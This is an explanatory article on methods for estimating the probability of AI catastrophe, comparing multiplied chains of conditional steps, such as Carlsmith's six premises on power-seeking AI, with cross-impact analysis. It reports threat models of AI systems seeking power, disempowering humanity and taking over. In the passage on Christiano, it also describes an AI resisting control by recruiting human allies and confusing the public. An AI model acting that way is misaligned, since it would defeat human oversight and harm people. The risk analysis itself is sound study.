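# Multiplying independent steps versus cross-impact analysis in estimating the risk of AI catastrophe

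## What the two approaches are and what "independent" means

Multiplying steps and cross-impact analysis are two ways to estimate the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe. To use the first, a forecaster lists the steps, which are the events or conditions that would have to occur before the catastrophe, gives each a probability, and multiplies the probabilities together. In cross-impact analysis, which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed in 1966 for forecasting in general, the forecaster starts with a similar list and estimates how each event would change the probability of the others. The two approaches can produce very different estimates from the same list. Critics often object that multiplying treats the steps as independent, but "independent" can refer to several assumptions, which distort an estimate in different ways.

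### What the estimates are about

Both approaches estimate the probability that AI causes a catastrophe by some stated date, which researchers often call P(doom). According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, "doom" generally covers human extinction, permanent disempowerment of humanity or the collapse of civilization. The exact scenarios vary between estimates, and there is no standard method for estimating the probability.

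Mass death, extinction and permanent loss of control need separate estimates. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a large and healthy population could be permanently disempowered, while a disaster with extraordinary mortality could leave survivors able to rebuild. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes cases mainly by permanence. It uses "strict" loss of control for maximum harm that nobody can contain, above all extinction, and "bounded" loss of control for less absolute cases.

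Some estimates are even narrower. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimates the probability that, by 2070, AI systems that seek power because their objectives are flawed will permanently disempower roughly all humans. The estimate excludes a pandemic that a terrorist starts with the help of an obedient AI system, however many people it kills.

A risk estimate depends on the period it covers as well as the outcome. Avoiding extinction for a fixed period is different from avoiding it forever, and Sienicki and Sienicki warn against directly combining estimates that use different horizons or definitions. Someone multiplying steps therefore should not combine a figure for one step by 2040 with a figure for the next by 2070.

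### Marginal, conditional and joint probability

Take two events, with invented numbers. Event A is that, by 2050, AI systems can outplan human experts in business, politics and war. Event B is that, by 2050, AI systems do over a trillion dollars of damage in pursuit of aims their developers never intended. Weaker systems could also bring about B, though less easily. Now picture 100 equally likely futures:

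| | B happens | B does not happen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A happens | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| A does not happen | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The marginal probability of an event is its probability without any assumptions about the other events. For B that is 25 out of 100, or 0.25. The conditional probability of B given A is the probability of B among only the futures in which A happens, which is 20 out of 50, or 0.40. The joint probability, the chance that both happen, is 20 out of 100, or 0.20.

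The chain rule connects them:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) = 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20

For three events it becomes P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B), and in longer chains each new factor is conditional on everything before it. This identity follows from the definition of conditional probability and holds whether or not the events are related. It does not depend on the order of events in time, since P(B) × P(A given B) = 0.25 × 0.80 also gives 0.20.

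A and B are independent if learning that A has happened doesn't change the probability of B, so that P(B given A) = P(B). Multiplying their marginal probabilities gives the right joint probability if and only if they are independent. The events in the table are positively dependent, meaning that A makes B more likely, so the product, 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.125, is well below the true joint probability of 0.20.

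Suppose instead that the 20 and the 5 trade places and the other two cells change to 45 and 30, perhaps because the arrival of very capable systems frightens governments into strict oversight. The marginal probabilities and their product stay the same, but the true joint probability drops to 0.05, so the product is now 2.5 times the true value. This is negative dependence, and the marginal probabilities alone cannot distinguish it from the first case.

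Two steps can be dependent without either causing the other if they share a common cause, a fact about the world that affects the probability of both. One candidate is the difficulty of alignment, the problem of getting an AI system's objectives to match what people intend. If alignment is very hard, developers are more likely to build systems with bad objectives and more likely to fail when they try to correct those systems.

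Even repeated attempts at the same thing can be dependent. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of attackers trying to get fraudulent emails past an AI detector. A simple model might treat every attempt as independent, with the same chance of success. But real attackers use what they learn from their first 100 failures to design attempt 101, so the simple model understates the chance that an email eventually gets through.

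### A chain of steps and a table of influences

Carlsmith's report is the best-known example of a multiplied chain. Its six premises run from the feasibility of powerful, goal-directed AI systems to the claim that the resulting disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, and Carlsmith conditions each one on all the earlier ones. The product was about 5 percent in 2021, though Carlsmith's overall estimate had risen above 10 percent by May 2022.

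Work on narrower dangers uses the same structure. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) splits an attack into stages, gives each stage a probability of success conditional on success at all the earlier ones, and multiplies these probabilities. If some stages are physical and hard, an AI system that makes the informational stages much easier may barely raise the product. But if automated laboratories and DNA synthesis turned the physical barriers into informational ones, one technical development would raise several factors together. The product would still be exact if the analyst revised every factor that development affected.

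A cross-impact analyst lists every event both down the side and along the top of a table. Each cell holds an expert's answer to a question that Gordon (1994), in *Cross-Impact Method*, phrases as "If event m occurs, what is the new probability of event n?" An expert might reply that the probability of n rises from 0.50 to 0.75. A computer then simulates the whole set of events many times, adjusting the probabilities as events happen or fail to happen. The share of runs in which an event occurs is its revised probability.

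Two events can also influence each other. For example, faster progress in AI might make regulation more likely, and regulation might slow progress. The cross-impact table has a cell for each effect, but a chain cannot show both directly because each step is conditional only on the steps before it.

Cross-impact analysis requires many more judgments than a chain. A chain of six steps needs six probabilities, whereas a table of six events needs six initial probabilities and 30 answers about influence. Gordon reports that most studies include between 10 and 40 events, which means between 90 and 1,560 such answers. Like the probabilities in a chain, these answers usually don't come from data, because the method, as Turoff and Banuls (2011) describe it, is for events that may happen only once and so have no useful statistical record.

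Each cell in the table gives the effect of one event on another. The third factor in a chain is the probability of C given both A and B, and a table of pairs has no cell for that, so the table doesn't contain all the information in the chain.

The initial probabilities can also mean different things. Gordon describes some studies in which experts judge each event on the assumption that none of the others has occurred, and others in which they keep the whole set of possibilities in mind. Only the second practice yields a marginal probability. In the example above, an expert who considers B "in isolation" by imagining a world without A should answer 0.10 (5 out of 50). The marginal probability of B is 0.25, and the chain requires 0.40, the probability of B given A. An expert asked a loosely worded question about B could give any of these three answers.

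### Conjunctive and disjunctive models

In a conjunctive model, catastrophe requires every one of several steps, while in a disjunctive model any one of several routes is enough. The EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives Carlsmith's six premises as its example of a conjunctive model. Its disjunctive example is the work of Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who argued in 2022 that many separate conditions could each bring about ruin. Engineers draw the same distinction with AND gates and OR gates in a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes.

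A conjunction cannot be more probable than its least probable step, and a disjunction cannot be less probable than its most probable route. These limits hold whether or not the steps or routes are independent, so a model can be conjunctive without assuming that its steps are independent.

Most realistic models mix the two forms. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) has this formula:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

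Here p₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives, and p₂ is the probability that it then takes over. A takeover leads to doom if the AI is misaligned (p₃) or if it is aligned but will not accept correction (p₄). The formula multiplies the probabilities along each path and adds the two results. Because an AI cannot be both misaligned and aligned, only one path can occur, so adding them requires no assumption about independence as long as each p is conditional on the earlier steps in its path.

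Whether a model is called conjunctive or disjunctive can also depend on how much of the world it covers and which outcome it describes. *ai doom is not only disjunctive* treats the risk from any single project to build highly general AI as conjunctive and fairly unlikely, and the risk from all such projects over time as disjunctive and so more likely. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) classifies the ways humanity might survive. For example, powerful AI systems might have goals that keep them from destroying us, or people might be able to reliably detect and disable any that would. The model is disjunctive about survival, since any one of these ways is enough, and therefore conjunctive about doom, which requires all of them to fail.

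### Four assumptions that share one name

Touzet and colleagues write that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook how the probabilities of different events depend on one another. This criticism could refer to any of four assumptions, and an estimate may rely on one of them without the others.

One mistake is to use marginal probabilities where the chain rule needs conditional ones. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad openly restates the six premises of Carlsmith's argument without their conditions. This does no harm there, since Thorstad is criticising the argument and does not multiply anything. But a reader who assigned marginal probabilities to the restated premises and multiplied them would count some chances of failure more than once. For example, one premise is that "this problem" will scale to the full disempowerment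 of humanity, which can only be true if there is a problem to scale. Its marginal probability already includes the chance that earlier steps fail, and the multiplication would count that chance again.

Careful wording does not entirely remove the difficulty. Carlsmith worries that people may struggle to imagine learning that the earlier premises are true, and so may treat the premises as less correlated than they are. Multiplying marginal probabilities makes the estimate too low if the steps make one another more likely, and too high if they make one another less likely.

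Some analysts account for part of the dependence between steps. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) multiplies the success probabilities of successive tactics in an attack, but first makes them depend on the AI system's scores on shared benchmarks. Two tactics that both get easier with better AI are then correlated through the score. The model still assumes conditional independence, meaning that once the score is known, success at one tactic gives no further information about success at the next. This assumption is weaker than ordinary independence and easier to defend, but it fails if, for example, a skilled attacker is better at every tactic regardless of the AI.

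A separate assumption is that uncertainties about the inputs are independent of one another. An estimator may be unsure whether the right conditional probability for a step is 20 percent or 60 percent, which Bates, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, calls parameter uncertainty. The usual way to handle this is a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each input from a range, calculates the result and repeats the process thousands of times. If it draws every input separately, a pessimistic value for one step doesn't make a pessimistic value for the next any more likely. But someone who has underestimated the difficulty of alignment has probably erred in the same direction at several steps. Separate draws then usually make the spread of results too narrow and the average product too low, even if every input is a properly conditional probability.

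The remaining two assumptions concern routes and safeguards. Suppose a model has two routes to catastrophe, each with a probability of 10 percent. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 percent. If they share the same causes and always occur together, the chance is 10 percent. Treating related routes as independent can therefore make the total too high. Sienicki and Sienicki do not assume the routes are independent, because competition between developers may weaken safeguards and failures inside organizations may widen access to dangerous systems, either of which can contribute to both accidents and misuse.

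If safeguards share a weakness, treating them as independent can make the estimated chance that all of them fail much too low. Two safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time will both fail 1 percent of the time if their failures are independent, but as much as 10 percent of the time if one flaw defeats both. Svarc, a critic of *AI Survival Stories*, describes its approach as a "swiss cheese" model, in which harm gets through only where the holes in the protective layers line up. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that the structural relationships between the layers in that model make the probability of doom higher than it first appears, at least for someone with no grounds to favour one possibility over another. Because a shared weakness can also make the total for several routes too high, an estimate that includes both routes and safeguards can contain both errors.

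## Estimates that multiply a chain of steps

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's chain concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. And they have a reasonably accurate picture of what they could do with power over people. For short, call these advanced systems. The premises all have a deadline of 2070, and Carlsmith gives each a probability on the assumption that every earlier one is true:

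1. It becomes possible and affordable to build advanced systems: 65 percent.
2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80 percent.
3. It is much harder to build advanced systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy: 40 percent.
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that together do more than a trillion dollars of damage: 65 percent.
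5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity: 40 percent.
6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, roughly an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilization: 95 percent.

Multiplying the premises' probabilities in order lowers the result from 65 percent to 52, 21, 14, 5.4 and then 5.1 percent. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit one of the premises, such as one that starts with a system somebody built out of scientific curiosity. The May 2022 note raises the overall estimate above 10 percent but gives no new figures for the separate premises, so readers cannot tell which ones changed.

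Carlsmith's explanations for the numbers rely on the earlier premises being true. Carlsmith thinks the fourth premise would be much less likely without the second and third. If those two are true, developers are probably building systems that would seek power, and some will want to deploy them anyway. Carlsmith gives three reasons for the 35 percent chance that the fourth premise still fails: people may learn from smaller failures first, the systems may be too limited in their capabilities or time horizons to do so much damage, and the people in charge have strong incentives to avoid such costly mistakes. On the fifth premise, Carlsmith points out that a trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far less severe than the disempowerment of humanity. Carlsmith still gives this premise 40 percent, rather than something much lower, because a world that has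 failed to prevent that much damage is already in serious trouble.

Several of the premises plausibly share causes. The difficulty of alignment affects the third, fourth and fifth. So does the speed of progress, since rapid growth in capabilities leaves less time to learn from failures and correct them. How well companies and governments respond to early accidents affects the fourth and fifth. The multiplication is still correct provided each probability takes into account what the truth of the earlier premises implies about these causes.

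As a check, Carlsmith regrouped the argument into three premises: advanced systems become feasible (65 percent), safe ones are much harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones (35 percent), and the unsafe ones disempower people on a catastrophic scale (20 percent). The middle figure is lower than the 40 percent in the longer chain because it is not conditional on strong incentives to build the systems. The product, 4.6 percent, is slightly lower than the six-premise result. It should be at least as high, because any future that satisfies all six premises also satisfies these three. The inconsistency is small compared with the range of about 1 to 40 percent that Carlsmith gets by putting low and high estimates into the six-premise chain.

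Dropping the conditions matters far more. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) restates the six premises as unconditional claims and acknowledges the change in a footnote. This is harmless in a paper about whether AI systems would seek power at all, but it could cause a very large error for anyone who multiplies the probabilities. If each premise can be true only when the earlier ones are, then on Carlsmith's figures the marginal probabilities are the running products above: 65, 52, 21, 14, 5.4 and 5.1 percent. The last is already the probability that all six premises are true, so multiplying all six figures would give 0.0026 percent, which is nearly 2,000 times too low.

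### The reviewers' estimates

Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that employed Carlsmith, asked a range of people to review the report, and twelve of them gave estimates. Their overall probabilities run from 0.00002 percent to more than 77 percent. The table gives the answers, in percent, of six reviewers who answered every question: Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Neel Nanda, Christian Tarsney, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Thorstad. The premises are numbered as above.

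| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product | Stated overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 44 | 65 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 | 30 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 | 9 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |

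Moderate disagreements on several premises can greatly change the final estimate. Aschenbrenner gives the second, third and fourth premises the same probabilities as Carlsmith and gives each of the others about half Carlsmith's probability, or a little less, which makes his final figure ten times lower. Thorstad's extremely low total, by contrast, comes mostly from the low probabilities he gives two premises: that safe systems will be much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones, and that power-seeking will scale to full disempowerment.

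Kokotajlo's overall estimate is well above the product of the six answers. The gap isn't necessarily an error, because the product covers only catastrophes that satisfy every premise, and Kokotajlo also worried that multiplying many stages biases the result.

Two of the reviewers identified a possible common cause. Kokotajlo observed that much of the optimism about AI risk depends on warning shots, which are failures serious enough to alarm people but small enough to recover from. Nanda wanted to make them a separate variable in the chain. An analyst could then estimate the later premises separately for worlds with and without clear warnings, and average the two results weighted by each world's probability. At present, every forecaster has to do this averaging mentally.

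Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* gives the highest estimate. It uses the three-premise version and assigns conditional probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 percent, for a product of about 77 percent. The first is 1.3 times Carlsmith's, the second 2.7 times and the third almost five times, so the two disagree mostly about what happens once advanced systems are feasible. Soares expects an AI system's abilities to jump as its thinking gets deeper, and believes that good enough thinking is all it would take to design weapons that could kill everyone. This view is a reason to raise the probabilities of both later premises, because it implies that dangerous systems would give little warning and be hard to stop.

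Soares thinks timing also matters to the later premises. Soares's remaining hope lies mostly in having more time than expected, and Soares would give much better odds if such systems arrived after 2070. Learning that they arrive before 2070 therefore makes failure more likely. Soares thinks even 77 percent is probably too low, partly because some catastrophes would not fit all three premises and partly because of the "multi-stage fallacy", the alleged tendency of long chains of steps to produce low estimates.

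### The superforecaster panel

Most of Carlsmith's reviewers were already interested in AI risk or the philosophy around it. To get an outside view, Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment Inc., which works with "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. In September 2022, 21 of them, ten classed as AI experts and eleven as non-experts, read the report and answered questions separately. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where the forecasters could challenge one another and revise their answers, and where other superforecasters added theirs. After a final round of updates in May 2023, Good Judgment took the median of everyone's latest forecasts. For each question, forecasters were told to assume that all the earlier premises were true.

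| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Panel, September 2022 | Panel, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
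| Stated overall | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

By May 2023 the panel thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that people would build tempting but unsafe systems, and far less likely that they would then fail to contain them. The panel's medians for the first three steps multiply to 42 percent, twice Carlsmith's 21 percent, while its medians for the last three multiply to 0.5 percent, compared with his 25 percent.

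The panel's stated overall probability of 1 percent is about five times the product of its medians, but in September 2022 the product was three times the stated figure. The current gap doesn't prove that forecasters neglect dependence when they go step by step, because the product of the medians can differ from the median overall probability even if no one makes a mistake. For example, if three forecasters give a pair of steps 90 and 20 percent, 20 and 90 percent, and 20 and 20 percent, the median for each step is 20 percent and the product of the medians is 4 percent. But the forecasters' own products are 18, 18 and 4 percent, with a median of 18 percent.

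Most of the 21 forecasters gave an overall figure close to the product of their own six numbers, but two of the AI experts gave much higher ones. One gave 15 percent, though the six numbers multiply to 0.4 percent, and the other gave 5 percent, though they multiply to 0.007 percent. Each expert's overall figure is identical to their answer on disempowerment, so they may have misread the last question rather than corrected for a bias in the chain.

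On broader questions, the panel also gave a 40 percent chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people in all areas) will arrive by 2070. It gave a 6 percent chance that, if AGI arrives by then, loss of control over it will lead to extinction or drastically curtail humanity's future by 2200. Together, these estimates imply a 2.4 percent chance of both. This is consistent with the 1 percent estimate because it allows another 130 years for the catastrophe and does not require the six premises.

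Carlsmith lowered the estimate only somewhat in response. Carlsmith found the forecasters' written arguments mostly unpersuasive and doubted how far a good record on short-term questions carries over to questions about events decades away. Carlsmith also considers the sixth premise largely a question of ethics, on which forecasting skill may not help much. If the panel's figure for that premise were replaced with Carlsmith's 95 percent, the panel's product would still be only 0.5 percent.

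### Ten steps to transformative AI

Some chains estimate only whether very capable AI will arrive. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), written for an Open Philanthropy contest, uses the contest's demanding definition: AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Such systems must also be in large-scale use by 2043.

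| Step | Probability given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| The cost of running AGI falls below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one human | 16% |
| Companies invent good, cheap robots and build them at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Human regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
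| AI itself doesn't cause a delay, for example by advising people to slow down | 90% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't | 95% |
| Product | 0.4% |

The lowest figure, 16 percent, comes from comparing computers with the human brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that computer hardware is about 100,000 times less efficient than a brain. They expect it to improve by no more than a factor of 100 or so within 15 years, which would leave it about 1,000 times less efficient. The step therefore succeeds mainly if AGI needs much less computation than they think a brain performs.

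Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that multiplying ten probabilities will almost certainly give a low result, but they deny that theirs are unconditional. They expect companies to build chip factories and power plants much faster than today in a world on track for transformative AI, so their conditional probability for that step is substantially higher than their unconditional one. They also expect AGI to make governments more likely to regulate and threatened countries more likely to start wars, so conditioning lowers some of their other probabilities.

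They may still have underestimated some of the connections. The amount of computation AGI needs affects both the cost of running it and the number of chips the world must make. If AGI passes the $25 test, it probably needs relatively little computation, so making enough chips should be easier too. The later steps also depend on when the earlier ones happen. If researchers find the right algorithms in 2028, there are 15 years left to build robots and factories, but if they find them in 2041, there are only two. A conditional probability of 46 or 60 percent has to average over all these dates.

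By late 2026, AI systems can produce original mathematical research and finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They don't yet meet the definition, which also covers physical work, but the first two steps look much more likely than they did in 2023. Raising both to 100 percent and changing nothing else brings the estimate to only 1.7 percent. Raising the third to 100 percent as well brings it to about 10 percent, because the robots, the factories and the five possible derailments remain uncertain. But the chain is conditional, so the remaining probabilities have to be revised too. Early success with software leaves more years for the physical steps and provides more capable AI to help with them, though by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's reasoning it should also increase the danger of war and regulation.

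The 0.4 percent also cannot simply replace the first step of a chain that ends in catastrophe. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that an AI system could become superhuman but remain too expensive to meet their definition. They add that cost is irrelevant if the danger is a single attack on humanity, such as one with an engineered virus, because the system needs to succeed only once. Carlsmith's first premise requires neither robots nor low running costs, which is one reason he could reasonably give it 65 percent.

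### Bentham's Bulldog's five stages

The blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog made a five-stage estimate while reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares. Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares and Yudkowsky also work, quotes the numbers and confirmed their meaning with the blogger. Each stage is a chance for humanity to escape:

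1. Nobody ever builds AI systems that could seize power: 10 percent.
2. Ordinary training with human feedback makes such systems safe enough: 70 percent.
3. If it doesn't, more sophisticated alignment methods do: 70 percent.
4. If those fail too, people catch the systems doing something frightening, shut them down and ban them until they can solve the problem: 60 percent.
5. If that fails, AI still turns out to be unable to defeat humanity: 20 percent.

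Catastrophe requires all five escapes to fail, so its probability is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6 percent. This covers only misaligned AI. Bentham's Bulldog separately puts the risk from misuse at 8 percent. The first stage extends to "the very distant future", so the result isn't directly comparable with Carlsmith's estimate for 2070. The blogger is still alarmed by the result and wants the world to do much more to prevent a catastrophe.

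Bentham's Bulldog says explicitly that each probability is conditional on the earlier ways of avoiding catastrophe having failed. Harms replies that saying so is not enough, and objects in particular to the blogger's appeal to an "outside view" at each stage. Harms argues that once a forecaster has assumed several specific failures, a general sense of uncertainty is no longer a good guide, because the forecaster is now reasoning about a particular scenario.

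This objection is strongest for the second and third stages, because both depend on how hard alignment is. If ordinary training has failed on systems powerful enough to take over, that is evidence that alignment is hard, which makes more sophisticated methods look less promising. Yet the blogger gives both stages 70 percent. The blogger may have already lowered the figure for the sophisticated methods to account for this. If not, and the right figure for the third stage is 40 percent, the total doubles to 5.2 percent.

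Political willingness to stop AI development connects two other stages. Harms reports that the 10 percent at the first stage includes the possibility of a global ban. By the fourth stage, the world has already failed to impose a lasting ban, which suggests that governments find bans difficult. But the fourth stage also involves AI systems that people have caught trying to do harm, which could produce a much stronger reaction than a theoretical warning. An estimate of the conditional probability has to account for both facts, and it is not obvious which matters more.

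### A direct judgement

A forecaster can also judge the final outcome directly. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, did this at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He opened with the claim that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals run the world as humans do now, and that even a president would be as powerless to stop them as an ordinary person facing the US military.

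Christiano has also estimated the risk of AI takeover, at about 10 percent for the next year (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*) and near 50 percent over three years if AI companies fail to take proactive steps (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*). The three-year figure is a conditional probability, though it doesn't come from multiplying a chain of steps. To turn it into an overall risk, one would need the chance that the companies act and the risk if they do. If, for illustration, that chance were 40 percent and that risk 10 percent, the overall risk would be 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 34 percent.

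In Patel's (2026) interview *Paul Christiano*, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year at one in three, if nobody slows down. Dividing the 10 percent risk of takeover by this figure gives an estimate for one step in the chain, suggesting that such a system, once it existed, would take over within the year about 30 percent of the time. But the division works only if a takeover requires such a system and both numbers rest on the same assumption about slowing down.

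Christiano's figures are far higher than the 5.4 percent that Carlsmith's chain gives for disempowerment by 2070, even though they cover a much shorter period. Some of the difference may come from Christiano not breaking his estimate into steps, but he is also a different forecaster and gave his figures after five more years of rapid progress in AI.

A direct judgement can account for connections that are hard to put in a chain of steps. For example, Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* Christiano's argument that an AI system resisting control could recruit human allies and make it unclear to the public who was causing the trouble. The takeover attempt would itself weaken the government's response. But with a direct judgement, other people can't see how much weight Christiano gave to this or find exactly where they disagree with him. Carlsmith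 adds that a direct forecast can hide how many separate things would have to be true for the outcome to happen.

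## When the independent product is too low, too high or exact

If a forecaster multiplies marginal probabilities where the chain rule needs conditional ones, the direction of the error depends on whether the events make one another more or less likely and on whether the catastrophe requires all of them or only one.

### Two events

For two events, the size of the error is their covariance, a standard measure of how two quantities vary together. Let X equal 1 if A happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let Y do the same for B. The average of X is P(A) and the average of Y is P(B). X times Y equals 1 only if both events happen, so its average is P(A and B). The covariance is the average of X times Y minus the product of the two averages, which means that

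P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) + covariance

In the earlier example with 100 futures, where A was AI outplanning human experts and B was a trillion dollars of damage, the probability of both is 0.20, which is the independent product of 0.125 plus a covariance of 0.075. In the version where frightened governments impose strict oversight, the covariance is −0.075, so the probability of both is 0.05. The independent product is therefore too low when the covariance is positive and too high when it is negative.

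The covariance also equals P(A) × (1 − P(A)) × (P(B given A) − P(B given not A)). In the first version that is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.40 − 0.10), or 0.075 again. A forecaster who wants only the direction of the error can look only at the last bracket and ask whether B is more likely with A or without it.

The proportional error is the true joint probability divided by the independent product, which equals P(B given A) divided by P(B). It is 1.6 in the first version and 0.4 in the second. Salo, Tosoni and colleagues (2021) propose this ratio as the definition of a cross-impact in *Using cross‐impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment*. The ratio equals 1 when the events are independent, and it is the same whichever event comes first. In the first version, for example, P(A given B) divided by P(A) is also 1.6.

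Salo and colleagues show that the ratio of the joint probability to the independent product cannot exceed 1 divided by the larger of the two marginal probabilities. If one step has a probability of 95 percent, the joint probability can therefore be at most about 5 percent higher than the product. But if both steps have a probability of 1 percent, it can be up to 100 times the product.

Even a weak positive correlation can make the independent product much too low when the events are unlikely. In *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004) consider two events with probabilities of 29 and 22 percent. Their joint probability is 6.4 percent if they are independent and 10.1 percent if their correlation is 0.2. For two events with probabilities of 1 percent each, their formula with the same correlation gives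 about 0.21 percent, about 21 times the independent product of 0.01 percent.

The error reverses direction for the chance that at least one event happens. P(A or B) equals P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), so if P(A) and P(B) stay fixed, raising P(A and B) lowers P(A or B) by the same amount. If the two events were independent, at least one would happen in 62.5 of 100 futures. The true number is 55 in the first version and 70 in the second.

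The chance that neither event happens is 1 minus the chance that at least one does, so positive dependence raises the chance of neither too. *Large deviation upper bounds for sums of positively associated indicators* (2014) notes that researchers often tacitly assume this probability is close to what it would be if the events were independent, even when they know the events are positively related.

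The chance of at least one event is no smaller than the largest of the separate probabilities and no greater than their sum, so someone who wrongly assumes that five routes to catastrophe are independent can overstate the total by at most a factor of five. But the independent product can understate the chance that several unlikely events all happen by any factor.

### What the marginal probabilities leave open

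Without any information about dependence, marginal probabilities fix only a range for the joint probability. Its ends are the Fréchet bounds, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, who proved in 1935 that no narrower range is possible without more information. For n events with marginal probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

- the probability that all of them happen is at least p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1), or 0 if that is negative, and at most the smallest p;
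- the probability that at least one happens is at least the largest p, and at most p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ, or 1 if the sum is greater than 1.

The probability that every step succeeds can be no higher than that of the least likely step. The lower bound comes from the probabilities of failure, which are 1 − p₁ for step 1, 1 − p₂ for step 2, and so on. The chance that at least one step fails is greatest when no two steps fail in the same future, and it then equals the sum of these probabilities. Subtracting that sum from 1 gives the smallest possible chance that every step succeeds.

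Suppose a reader mistakes Carlsmith's six conditional probabilities (65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 percent) for marginal ones. They add up to 3.85, which is less than 5, so the lower bound on the joint probability is 0. The upper bound is the smallest of the six, 40 percent. The independent product, 5.1 percent, is only one of the possible values in that range. The joint probability would be 0 if, for example, the two steps at 40 percent never happened together. It would be 40 percent if those two always happened together and the other four always happened whenever they did.

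The range depends heavily on the numbers. Kokotajlo's answers to the same questions, misread in the same way, would give a range of 25 to 75 percent around a product of 44 percent. Most of his steps are likely, so the risk would be substantial even if no two of them ever failed together. Thorstad's answers would give a range of 0 to 0.1 percent. That is narrow in percentage points, but its upper end is more than 4,000 times the product of 0.00002 percent. Someone who misread these answers could safely conclude from them that the risk is low, but not how low.

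Engineers face the same problem when they estimate how often machines fail. Ferson and colleagues analyze a system in which a pump fills a pressure tank. The tank can rupture if it is defective, if the relay that controls the pump motor fails, or if a pressure switch fails together with at least one of three other electrical parts. If the failures are independent, the probability of a rupture is about 3.5 in 100,000 each time the system runs. Without any assumption about dependence, it could be anywhere from 3 to 14 in 100,000.

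Nearly all of the possible increase comes from the one route that requires two failures. The pressure switch fails once in 10,000 runs. If failures are independent, the switch and one of the other parts fail together less than twice in 100 million runs. If the switch failed only when one of the others did, they would fail together once in 10,000 runs. So an independence assumption can cause little error in most of a model but be wrong by a factor of thousands at a single point.

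From examples like this, Ferson and colleagues conclude that "the default should be no assumption rather than an independence assumption." They argue that having no evidence of dependence doesn't justify assuming independence, and that analysts who find the resulting range uncomfortably wide should look for more evidence. This is a sound warning, but a range of 0 to 40 percent is too wide to help a policymaker much. For most AI scenarios, a forecaster knows something about how the steps are related and should use it.

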